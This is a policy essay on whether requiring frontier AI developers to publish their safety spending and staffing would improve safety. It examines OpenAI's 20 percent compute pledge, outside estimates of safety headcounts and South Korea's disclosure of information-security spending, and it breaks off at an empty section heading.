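# Would Mandatory Disclosure of AI Developers' Safety Spending and Staffing Improve Safety?

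## What would be disclosed, and how disclosure is meant to work

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They put some of their resources into making models more capable, some into serving customers and some into safety. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, studying how it works inside, training it to refuse harmful requests and watching for misuse after release. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much goes to this work, because no developer publishes its safety spending or staffing in a form that can be compared with a rival's. A disclosure mandate would legally require each developer to publish how much it spends on safety and how many people work on it, but would let the developer decide both amounts.

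Governments have required disclosure from banks, factories, hospitals and restaurants. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared eighteen such policies in *Full Disclosure*. They began as sceptics but concluded that some policies clearly worked, while others were costly failures. Much of the difference depended on whether people could use the information when making decisions.

### Money, people and compute

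A law could measure safety effort in money, staff or compute. The money covers salaries, outside testers and computing bills. Staff are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one. Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train, test and run its models, and it is usually among the largest costs.

Compute deserves its own line in the disclosure because safety research runs on the same chips as a developer's other work. An hour of computing given to safety is an hour that neither earns revenue nor advances the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's compute among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Its model starts with 45 percent for customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety, but these are assumptions for a scenario,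 and the 5 percent is not based on any measurement.

The units also differ in how easily a developer could report them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) judge that researcher headcount would be fairly easy to compile because personnel departments already hold the records. They would break it down by team and exclude product builders and business, marketing and legal staff. Reporting compute would first require building a system to classify the purpose of each job run on the chips.

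Most proposals express the result as a safety ratio, which is safety spending, staff or compute divided by some chosen total. This ratio can rise when the total falls, even if safety work doesn't grow. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, including $6 billion on research, of which $300 million goes to safety. Its safety ratio is 5 percent if the total is research spending and 3 percent if the total is all spending. If the rules let it also count $300 million that it already spends on policing customer accounts, the first ratio rises to 10 percent. If research spending then doubles to $12 billion while safety spending, on the original definition, grows by $100 million to $400 million, the first ratio falls from 5 percent to 3.3 percent.

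This kind of ambiguity is already a problem in AI law. Some rules apply only to models above a threshold of cost or compute, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear accounting of these quantities opens loopholes. A safety ratio has two quantities to define, so developers could look for loopholes in either definition.

Even a well-defined safety ratio can leave out where extra safety compute came from. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from the customers' share leaves the arrival dates unchanged. The published safety share would be the same in both cases, so a developer would have to publish the whole compute split for readers to tell them apart.

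### A duty to publish, a floor and a pledge

Public debate tends to conflate disclosure mandates, spending floors and voluntary pledges. Under a disclosure mandate, a developer that spends almost nothing on safety complies with the law as long as it reports this. A floor sets a required minimum, which the same developer would violate. A voluntary pledge is a level that a company sets for itself and that is not legally binding, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its compute to alignment research.

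The best-known request for a specific level of spending is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, where Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety was neglected, citing estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned it. Those estimates leave out work that companies never publish, but they were the kind of evidence available. The work that would count towards the one-third included research into honesty, robustness and the inner workings of models, as well as reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and building defences against AI-enabled attacks. This list is broad enough that a company could reach one-third under it but fall far short under a narrower one.

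Bengio and colleagues did not ask for the figure to be public. They say regulators should require incident reporting, whistleblower protections, registration of key facts about models, monitoring of supercomputer use and access for outside auditors, but their list does not include budgets.

Most later proposals take a different approach. American state bills centre on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic has proposed a similar duty, with a named officer responsible for compliance. The company now argues, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency alone is no longer enough.

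*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests that developers devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, starting at perhaps 5 percent and rising to, for example, 25 percent. The project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects mix the two. It therefore proposes making developers publish the code and results of whatever they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used that share for capability research would then pay the full cost of work that benefited its competitors. The project acknowledges that researchers might avoid experimenting on the company's real systems for fear of leaking them, which would make the safety work less relevant. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, prefers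 incentives to a fixed minimum in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. These incentives would move resources towards safety research, or towards wider use of existing AI, once automated research crossed a risk threshold.

Hardly anyone has proposed that developers simply publish their safety share. Chan and colleagues come closest, recommending that companies track headcount by team and that governments set up confidential reporting of how companies distribute compute, perhaps with only industry-wide totals. Their purpose is to track how far AI is taking over AI research, so the safety share would be a by-product. Disclosure as a policy also depends on readers, and the only reader of confidential reports would be the government.

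### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues call the path from a published fact to a public benefit the "action cycle". Their favourite example is Los Angeles County, which since 1998 has required restaurants to display in their windows the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Diners who see a C eat elsewhere. Owners who lose customers, or expect to, clean their kitchens, and fewer people fall ill. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped.

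Carried over to AI, the cycle would run like this:

1. A developer publishes that safety takes 3 percent of its research budget, and a rival publishes 9.
2. Someone reads both figures and understands them.
3. That reader acts, say by taking a job at the rival.
4. The first developer sees the loss, or expects it, and moves people and compute into safety work.
5. The added work prevents harm that would otherwise have happened.

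If any of these steps fails, the policy does not improve safety, and the law requires only publication. Readers and companies are then free to do nothing in response, whereas a safety standard sets out what a company must do. Fung and colleagues see this freedom as what distinguishes disclosure mandates from other regulation.

They found that people often don't read disclosed information or don't act on it. People use a new fact when it serves a goal they already have, reaches them as they are deciding, and is easy to understand. Some policies don't meet these conditions. Employers must post data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but in one study workers could understand only about 60 percent of the contents. Companies must announce a plant closure sixty days ahead, which is generally too late to change the decision. Of the eight American policies they examined closely, they rated only two,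 restaurant grades and corporate financial reports, as deeply built into the decisions of both readers and companies. These ratings are their own judgments, based on studies of varying depth.

Disclosure can sometimes work even if only specialists read what is disclosed. Few American home buyers consult the data that banks publish about their mortgage lending, but community groups and bank regulators studied it, found racial discrimination, and pressed banks to change. They had the most success when a bank wanted approval for a merger.

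Companies may also improve before any customer reacts, because their managers care about reputation or because compiling a figure draws managers' attention to it. When a law made chief executives sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some said they had focused on the total for the first time. So a safety ratio could have some effect even if very few people read it, provided executives expected those readers to matter.

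### Who would read the figures

A developer would miss customers' money more than that of any other readers of the disclosures. A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier could ask for the ratio in its tender, but it buys on price, ability and reliability. It also has less to gain from the ratio than a diner in Los Angeles has from a restaurant's hygiene grade. The diner avoids getting food poisoning, while much of the harm that safety research might prevent, such as a terrorist attack planned with a model's help or the loss of human control over a model, would fall on people who never signed the contract.

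Investors could withhold capital or question the board. It is hard to predict whether they would push for more safety spending or less, because some may see a low safety ratio as a legal risk and others may see it as a saving.

Recruits and current staff look more promising. Skilled researchers can often choose among employers, and they could compare companies' figures when weighing job offers. Staff also know whether a reported safety team exists and what it does, so they can dispute a false number. Many of them evidently care about the direction of the industry. The AI Futures Project notes that over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace AI development. It is unclear whether a published percentage would change where these employees work, since they may already know more from friends at each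 company than a ratio could tell them.

Journalists and campaign groups could use the figures as community groups used mortgage data, ranking developers and asking why a figure suddenly fell. Regulators could use the figures to decide whom to inspect, or as a starting point for setting minimum levels of spending or staffing. Only regulators have the legal power to demand the records behind a figure.

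These readers would all need to agree roughly on what a good figure looks like. Everyone who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window knows that an A is better, but a high safety ratio could come from a careful developer, a wasteful one, or one whose models are dangerous enough to need the work.

### Inputs, outcomes and what can go wrong between them

Safety spending and staffing are input measures, like the hours a student spends studying. An outcome measure records results, such as what the student has learned. The Los Angeles restaurant grade works partly because it describes the state of the kitchen, which is much closer to an outcome than the cleaning budget would be.

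Spending and staffing may not lead to more safety. Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity to oversee AI research, which includes staff and monitoring tools, from the oversight a company achieves, and note that cost or negligence can leave capacity unused. Research may also fail. Bengio and colleagues ask for a third of the budget but say that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

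The argument for counting inputs anyway is that the worst AI outcomes can't be counted until it is too late to prevent them. The AI Futures Project makes this point in favour of forward-looking risk assessments, arguing that evaluating after the event is useless where a single failure is irreversible. A factory's injury record is informative because it covers many small accidents a year, but a developer's record would show no catastrophes until the first one happened.

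The easiest way to raise a reported spending or staffing figure is relabelling, which means moving existing work into the reported category without changing what anyone does. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) observe that some companies required to report toxic pollution made only "paper" changes in definitions or estimating techniques, although they judge that total releases of harmful chemicals also fell. Relabelling is easy in AI research because so many projects serve both safety and capability.

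Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people are rewarded for it. A teacher whose bonus depends on test scores will drill the test, and the scores will rise faster than the pupils' knowledge. Similarly, a developer under pressure over its safety headcount could hire junior staff into a safety department that has no say over releases. The hires would be real, so an auditor would find nothing false in the report.

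### Three tests

Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects, meaning that it changes what people do, from one that is effective, meaning that the change serves the policy's purpose. Shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar and more saturated fat have responded to the label without reducing their risk of heart disease. Disclosure of spending and staffing needs a further distinction, because the reported number can change while behaviour stays the same. That yields three questions to put to every case:

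- **Did the figure move?** The published series answers this, if the definition stayed constant.
- **Did the underlying activity move?** This takes evidence from outside the company's own report, such as payroll records, an audit or an inspection.
- **Did harm fall?** This takes data on outcomes, and preferably a comparison with companies that had no duty to publish, since harm may have been falling already.

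Published figures are easy to collect by design. Records of the activity behind them are scarcer, and studies that attribute a fall in harm to disclosure are the rarest. If nobody has measured harm in a particular case, that case is not evidence that disclosure failed to reduce it.

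## What is known of AI developers' safety spending and staffing

The closest any frontier developer has come to publishing a safety ratio is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it started a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". They hoped to solve the core technical problems in the same period. The announcement also advertised jobs, so the figure reached skilled recruits. Sutskever and Leike did not promise to report how much compute the work actually received.

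### What the team got

Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI revised each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. The team still published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

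One source told Kahn that the company never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented number), and call one chip running for one year a chip-year. The three readings then give:

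| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% each year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |

Giving safety research 20 percent of computing each year provides four times as much as giving it 5 percent each year. Leaving most of the safety computing to the last year would provide the same total as 5 percent each year, but in the first year the team would get only a twentieth of what it would get at 20 percent.

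The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the company's total as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI's stock of chips doubled every year, 20,000 chips would be 20 percent of the total in the first year but only 2.5 percent in the fourth. With 5,000 chips, the share in the fourth year would be about 0.6 percent.

In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary of the investigation by the newsletter Tech Brew. This fits what Kahn's sources said, although the two articles may rely on some of the same people. The figure is far below 20 percent a year and well below 5 percent a year, but it is about what the team would have received early on if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. In that case the company has until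 July 2027 to deliver the rest, so the figure does not strictly prove that OpenAI broke its promise. This would be a weak defence, since OpenAI disbanded the team it had created for the work and has not shown that anyone else's allocation is rising to make up the difference.

### What OpenAI told the senators

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20 percent compute pledge, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment and had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. NDTV (2024) reported that Altman then repeated on social media that the 20 percent was for the entire company's safety efforts.

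The 2023 announcement partly supports this answer, because Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected many teams to contribute. However, they promised the compute for one problem, aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. They described OpenAI's work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. If the company now counts product safety towards the 20 percent, it can meet part of the target with work it was already doing and had originally excluded, and nobody outside OpenAI could detect the relabelling.

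The senators also made it easy for OpenAI to avoid giving a number, by asking what percentage of compute went to safety research only if the company did not plan to honour the pledge. OpenAI said that it did, and restated the promise without giving a current percentage. The pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, but by then much of the discussion left out that limit. The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources", and Altman used nearly the same phrase. Either wording would make readers think the promise was much larger than it was.

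If a law had required OpenAI to report its safety compute every year, the company would have had to choose one of these readings by mid-2024. It is less clear that a report would have led OpenAI to give the team more compute. OpenAI had already staked its reputation on the number, and according to Kahn's sources, the team still didn't get the compute.

Staff knew about the shortage without a published figure, and some of them left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person at most tasks) had left by August 2024. Compute was only one of their complaints. Leike also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

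It was harder for them to correct the record in public. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, under which it could take back shares they had already earned. Altman said that the company had never used this clause and would change it. OpenAI later told the senators that it would not enforce such agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. If a disclosure mandate relies on staff to expose false figures, it needs to protect them from contracts like these.

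### Counting people from outside

Several outsiders have made their own estimates. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count safety staff at the leading developers. She called the result a rough estimate and wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

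Mentat points out that the count has no disclosed method or definition of a safety role. Alignment researchers, policy staff, moderators who police misuse and people who attack models to find weaknesses do different jobs, so it matters a great deal which of them the 373 includes. The 3.4 percent is also a share of all employees, including sales and legal staff, so it can't be compared with the one-third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues called for.

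An average over four companies also hides large differences between them. xAI's safety team reportedly has two or three people, and OpenAI's roughly 200. If the 373 includes both teams, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together account for about 170.

An independent researcher's count of the whole field in 2025 gave very different figures, with about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The researcher searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people each had. The estimates for AI developers, based partly on their published research, were 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The count had no entry for xAI.

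The 2025 count comes to 85 people at the companies where Olson found 373. The two estimates for OpenAI alone differ by a factor of about 13. They are only about six months apart, so hiring is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The 2025 count covered teams that worked full-time on technical safety research and left out engineers who did safety work some of the time. Its author acknowledged that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be too low.

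Readers who worked at some of the other organisations found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed as having 25 people in governance, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. Research groups like these usually name their staff on their websites, so their staff should be much easier to count than safety researchers at a company with thousands of employees.

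Job advertisements are another public source of information about the companies' priorities. For *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected advertisements in early March 2026. Research accounted for 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs accounted for 31 percent at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent.

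The job advertisement figures do not separate safety roles from other roles, and one advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none. But if hiring followed a pattern similar to the advertising, safety staff could easily have become a smaller share of each company even while their number grew.

### Counting publications

Another analysis looked at the companies' publications instead of their staff. Its author collected the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to classify each title as safety, capabilities or other. The share classified as safety rose over time at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, which surprised the author because Anthropic has a reputation as the company most concerned with safety.

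Commenters soon found reasons to doubt the result. The analysis had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research, and one commenter listed fifteen examples. If Anthropic gradually moved its safety posts there, the safety share on its main blog would fall even if its safety research increased. Google DeepMind publishes many papers on scientific uses of AI, which lower its safety share regardless of how much safety work it does on its language models. The analysis also gave a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took a large team a year.

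Developers rarely publish research that makes their leading models more capable, because it would help competitors, but they are more willing to publish safety research. A count of publications will therefore tend to overstate safety's share of the work on those models, by an amount that differs between companies and that outsiders can't estimate. Better data collection can't fix this. The commenter who raised the objection thought that only non-public data could answer the question. The author also claimed little for the analysis, describing it as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what people want to know.

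### Asking the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), partly from a survey that five of them returned. One survey question covered almost exactly what a disclosure mandate for staffing might require. The institute asked for each technical safety team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time equivalents. It gave examples of work that counted, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and studying a model's inner workings. It also asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research and to count each person only once.

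Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said how many people it employed. It reported "10+" at a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams and projects. Anthropic named four teams, with links to their web pages, and said there were more. Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind returned the survey but appears to have left this question blank. These companies know how many people they employ on each team, so they probably chose not to give numbers.

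The institute's expert panel gave Z.ai, the only company that disclosed a headcount, a D minus overall. The highest grade was Anthropic's C plus. A company's willingness to publish its headcount is therefore not a reliable sign that it is careful.

Team names are a poor substitute for staffing numbers. Preparedness, which assesses whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm, was the first subteam on the list that the company gave the institute. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained. Published headcounts for June and August would at least have let readers see whether the team had shrunk.

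xAI very probably has fewer safety staff than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits the reports of two or three people there. The evidence is too weak to rank the other three companies. OpenAI has the fewest safety researchers of the three in the 2025 count, but the most safety staff if the figure of roughly 200 is right. Even a correct ranking by headcount would not show which company devotes the largest share of its compute to safety.

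Developers disclose more about the money they give away than about their internal spending. In its survey answers, OpenAI said that the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit arm, had initially committed $25 billion to health, including curing disease, and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing of models and safety research. The foundation planned to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI didn't say how the money would be split between health and AI, so the amount for safety is unknown. It also reported $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health. Neither figure includes what OpenAI spends on its own safety staff and compute.

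No leading developer publishes its safety share, although the company with the highest share could use it to attract recruits. Its closest rival would then have a reason to publish too, since people might assume that a silent company had something to hide, and eventually only the worst companies would stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and it depends on outsiders being able to trust and compare the figures. In AI they can't yet do either. A company that published an honest 5 percent could find a rival claiming 10 percent under a looser definition. The highest share might also look embarrassingly small to the public.

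OpenAI's pledge gave its competitors another reason for caution. Because OpenAI had promised a specific share of its compute, journalists and senators could ask whether it had kept its word, a question that companies without such a pledge avoided. A mandate would remove this advantage of staying silent by requiring every developer to report.

### Securities filings

Stock market rules already require companies to publish a good deal about their finances. In the United States, a company must file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, before it first sells shares to the public. OpenAI submitted one in June 2026, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026), but the filing was confidential, so outside readers cannot use it. In September OpenAI decided to delay the sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs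 call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. In it, the company warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows AI safety closely, reviewed the filing in detail in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He put the company's cash at $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, but his main takeaways include no amount for safety. He would very likely have included a safety budget there if he had found one.

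He also thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is one critic's judgment, but if he is right, Anthropic may expect at least some investors to see safety spending as money lost. Publishing a safety ratio mainly for investors could then pressure developers to lower it.

American rules require public companies to report their total research and development costs and describe their workforces. Safety spending and staffing could be compared with those totals, but the rules do not require separate figures for safety, and companies have not volunteered them. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have filed annual reports for many years without publishing an AI safety budget. If more AI developers go public, they are therefore unlikely to disclose safety figures unless regulators require it.

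## South Korea's disclosure of information-security spending and staff

South Korea already requires this kind of disclosure for information security, the protection of computers and their data from intruders, theft and damage. Since 2022 large companies have had to publish each year how much they spend on it and how many staff they dedicate to it, though the law sets no minimum for either. Like AI safety, information security costs money without directly earning any, and it guards against failures that are rare at any one company but can harm millions of outsiders.

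### What companies must report

Article 13 of South Korea's Information Security Industry Act originally let companies choose whether to publish their information-security spending and staffing. In 2021 the National Assembly made publication compulsory for companies above a certain size, as Cha reported in *Introduction of Mandatory Information Security Disclosure System*. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which oversees the system, said the requirement would protect users and encourage companies to invest in security. It also hoped to promote the country's security industry, whose products those companies would buy.

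The government decided by decree which companies to cover. Its first draft included every listed company with annual sales of at least 50 billion won. The Korea Listed Companies Association objected that this would cover about 63 percent of listed companies, a quarter of them small or medium-sized, according to Lee, in *Sangjang Association*. The association also complained that the government had no clear plan for using the information, and that companies already faced penalties under privacy law for losing customers' data. The final decree raised the threshold to 300 billion won (about $206 million).

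By 2026 the duty covered 693 companies, as Bang (2026) reported in *Information-security disclosure duty extends to all listed companies next year*. Of these, 526 were listed companies above the sales threshold. The others were internet providers, data centres, cloud companies, major hospitals and online services with at least a million daily users.

Each company files by 30 June for the previous calendar year. It reports its information-security spending and staff, along with its security certifications and activities. It also reports its total information technology (IT) spending and staff, so readers can work out security's share of each.

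The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which runs the public website for the filings, publishes rules on what counts. DataGuidance's *South Korea* (2023) describes criteria for sorting a company's individual assets and expenses into IT and information security. A firewall is easy to classify, but a cloud contract that includes encryption is harder. Companies report staff figures to one decimal place, so they are not simple headcounts, and they can include outside contractors. Lotte Card, a credit card company, reported 28.1 internal and 8.4 external staff, according to Park Du-ho's *Lotte Card's security share stays below 10% even after hacking* (2026).

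The maximum fine for not filing is 10 million won, or about $7,000, which is trivial for companies of this size. But The Asia Business Daily reported that 594 of the 597 companies required to file in the first year did so. Other companies file voluntarily, partly because the government gives them a 30 percent discount on the fee for security certification.

Companies have complied even when their figures looked bad. In 2026, some drug and biotechnology companies reported having no dedicated security staff (Hong, 2026, *Investment in Information Security in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Sectors Has Increased*).

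### How accurate the figures are

At first the ministry could not legally require companies to hand over the records behind their figures. The Asia Business Daily reported that a later amendment allowed the ministry to check filings and demand corrections, with a fine of up to 10 million won for companies that refuse.

In 2024 the ministry and KISA checked 100 companies, and 96 of them had to correct their filings, according to The Asia Business Daily. The sample was not typical, because the ministry had picked companies that were filing late or for the first time, or that reported that security made up 20 percent or more of their IT spending and staff, several times the average.

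The 2025 check better shows how often large companies make mistakes. The ministry chose 26 companies with more than a million users and 14 telecommunications companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Did They Disclose Information Security Properly?*. Reviewers with accounting and auditing expertise examined the figures, and a committee of experts made the final decision. They told 21 of the 40 companies to amend their filings, according to the newspaper's *Information Security Disclosure Verification Results*. These companies were among the country's best-resourced and had been filing under the mandate for several years.

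These results don't prove that companies were exaggerating, because a correction can raise a figure as well as lower it. Samsung Electronics, one of the 40, seems to have corrected its security spending for 2024 down by about 2 percent. The figure first appeared as 356.2 billion won, but the agency's website later gave 347.8 billion. The three big mobile carriers were also among the 40, and their spending figures for 2024 stayed the same.

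An auditor can confirm that a company paid for the items it listed and that they count as security spending, but will find it much harder to tell from the accounts whether the company bought the right things or used them properly.

### Growth in security, and in everything else

In 2022, 658 companies filed disclosures, and the number grew every year until it reached 773 in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *This Year's Information Security Disclosure Companies Invest 2.4 Trillion Won* (2025). Combined security spending in the 2025 filings, which cover 2024, was 2.42 trillion won, up 14.3 percent on the year before. Dedicated staff rose by 10.7 percent to about 8,506.

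Very little of that year's growth came from companies new to the disclosure. Among 679 companies that had filed two years in a row, spending grew by 13.8 percent and staff by 9.9 percent.

The ministry argued that companies invest more the longer they disclose. As evidence, it compared those 679 companies with 559 that had filed four years in a row, whose spending had grown by 48.3 percent. But the 48.3 percent almost certainly covers three years of growth, from the 2022 to the 2025 filings, while the 13.8 percent covers only one. Growth of 48.3 percent over three years is about 14 percent a year, practically the same rate as for the 679 companies. The groups also overlap heavily, because every company that filed for four years also filed for the last two.

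A more serious difficulty is that companies were spending more on IT overall. *Korean Companies Neglect Information Security Investment in the AI Era* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports an analysis of 585 companies by the research firm CEO Score. From 2022 to 2024, their security spending rose by 26 percent, from 1.77 trillion won to 2.24 trillion, while their total IT spending rose by 25 percent. Security's share of IT spending was 6.1 percent in 2022, 6.0 percent in 2023 and 6.2 percent in 2024.

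Security spending grew by 466 billion won. It would have grown by about 451 billion if it had only kept pace with IT spending, so disclosure could explain at most the remaining 15 billion. The share could be larger if disclosure also led companies to spend more on IT or kept security spending from falling behind IT spending. Security spending also rose from 0.10 to 0.13 percent of sales, but a company that runs more of its business on computers has more to protect.

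These figures start after the duty took effect, so they would miss any jump in spending when companies first had to publish. They also can't show what companies would have done without the law. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), which surveyed about 300 security chiefs in each of 2025 and 2026, found that security budgets were rising more generally in this period.

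The 2026 filings, which cover 2025, show large increases at several well-known companies. Samsung Electronics reported spending 412.1 billion won, up 18.5 percent, and having 1,133 dedicated staff (Kwon, 2026, *Samsung Electronics invested 412.1 billion won in information security last year*). The internet companies Naver and Kakao reported record spending (Yoo, 2026, *Naver and Kakao's information-security investment at an all-time high*). At five large IT service companies, security spending rose by 25 percent over three years, while total IT spending rose by 17.9 percent. Kang (2026), in *Five IT service companies raise security investment*, attributed this to the growing risk of leaks and sophisticated hacking as generative AI spreads.

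### The breaches of 2025

Three of the country's best-known companies suffered major breaches in 2025: the mobile carrier SK Telecom in April, its rival KT in September and the online retailer Coupang in November. All three had been publishing their security spending.

When the SK Telecom breach came to light, the most recent public figures were for 2023. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, had spent about 61 billion won on security that year, slightly less than its smaller rival LG Uplus. In the 2024 figures, published two months after the breach, security made up 4.2 percent of SK Telecom's IT spending, compared with 6.3 percent at KT and 7.4 percent at LG Uplus. Someone ranking the carriers' risk by these ratios would have put SK Telecom first.

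The same method would have failed for the other companies. KT had the second-largest security budget of the 585 companies in CEO Score's analysis, at 125.0 billion won, and Coupang the third-largest, at 86.1 billion. LG Uplus also had a hacking or data-leak incident in 2025, despite having the highest ratio of the three carriers.

Government inspections did no better than disclosure at revealing weaknesses. In August 2025 a ministry official said that emergency on-site inspections of SK Telecom, KT, Coupang and four other companies had found nothing unusual, but the KT breach emerged the following month. If on-site inspectors miss a company's weaknesses, an annual spending figure is unlikely to reveal them.

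The security company AhnLab, in *Changing the standard for corporate security* (2026), blamed the large breaches of 2025 on basic failures such as unencrypted data, missing security updates and poor control over access. AhnLab sells security services, so it has an interest in telling companies that they need better management. But if it is right, some of the breached companies needed to use their existing budgets more carefully at least as much as they needed larger ones.

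The carriers' next filings looked quite different from one another, as Ahn (2026) reported in *Three mobile carriers all raised information-security investment*:

| Carrier | Security spending, 2024 → 2025 (billion won) | Share of IT spending | Dedicated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 65.2 → 111.1 | 4.2% → 7.2% | 219.2 → 400.5 |
| KT | 125.0 → 127.6 | 6.3% → 6.3% | 290.2 → 317.1 |
| LG Uplus | 82.8 → 96.6 | 7.4% → 7.7% | 292.9 → 351.3 |

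SK Telecom was already publishing its security spending in 2024, when that spending grew by only 7.5 percent. It grew by 70 percent in the year of the breach. The breach and the public anger that followed probably did far more than disclosure to change the company's budget, though the published figures let outsiders see the change.

KT's spending rose by 2 percent, but its breach came late in the year. In *Three telecom companies invested 367.6 billion won in information security last year*, Park Soo-hyung (2026) expected a larger change in KT's next filing because the company planned its main security investments for 2026. Coupang had even less time to respond before the end of 2025, so its 2026 spending, due for publication by June 2027, will be a better measure of its reaction.

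KT's staffing figures are more troubling for supporters of disclosure. KT reported 336.6 dedicated security staff in its 2024 filing but only 290.2 a year later, shortly before its breach. Some of the fall may reflect a change in how KT counted its staff. If KT did cut staff, having to publish the lower number did not stop it.

### What the ratios conceal

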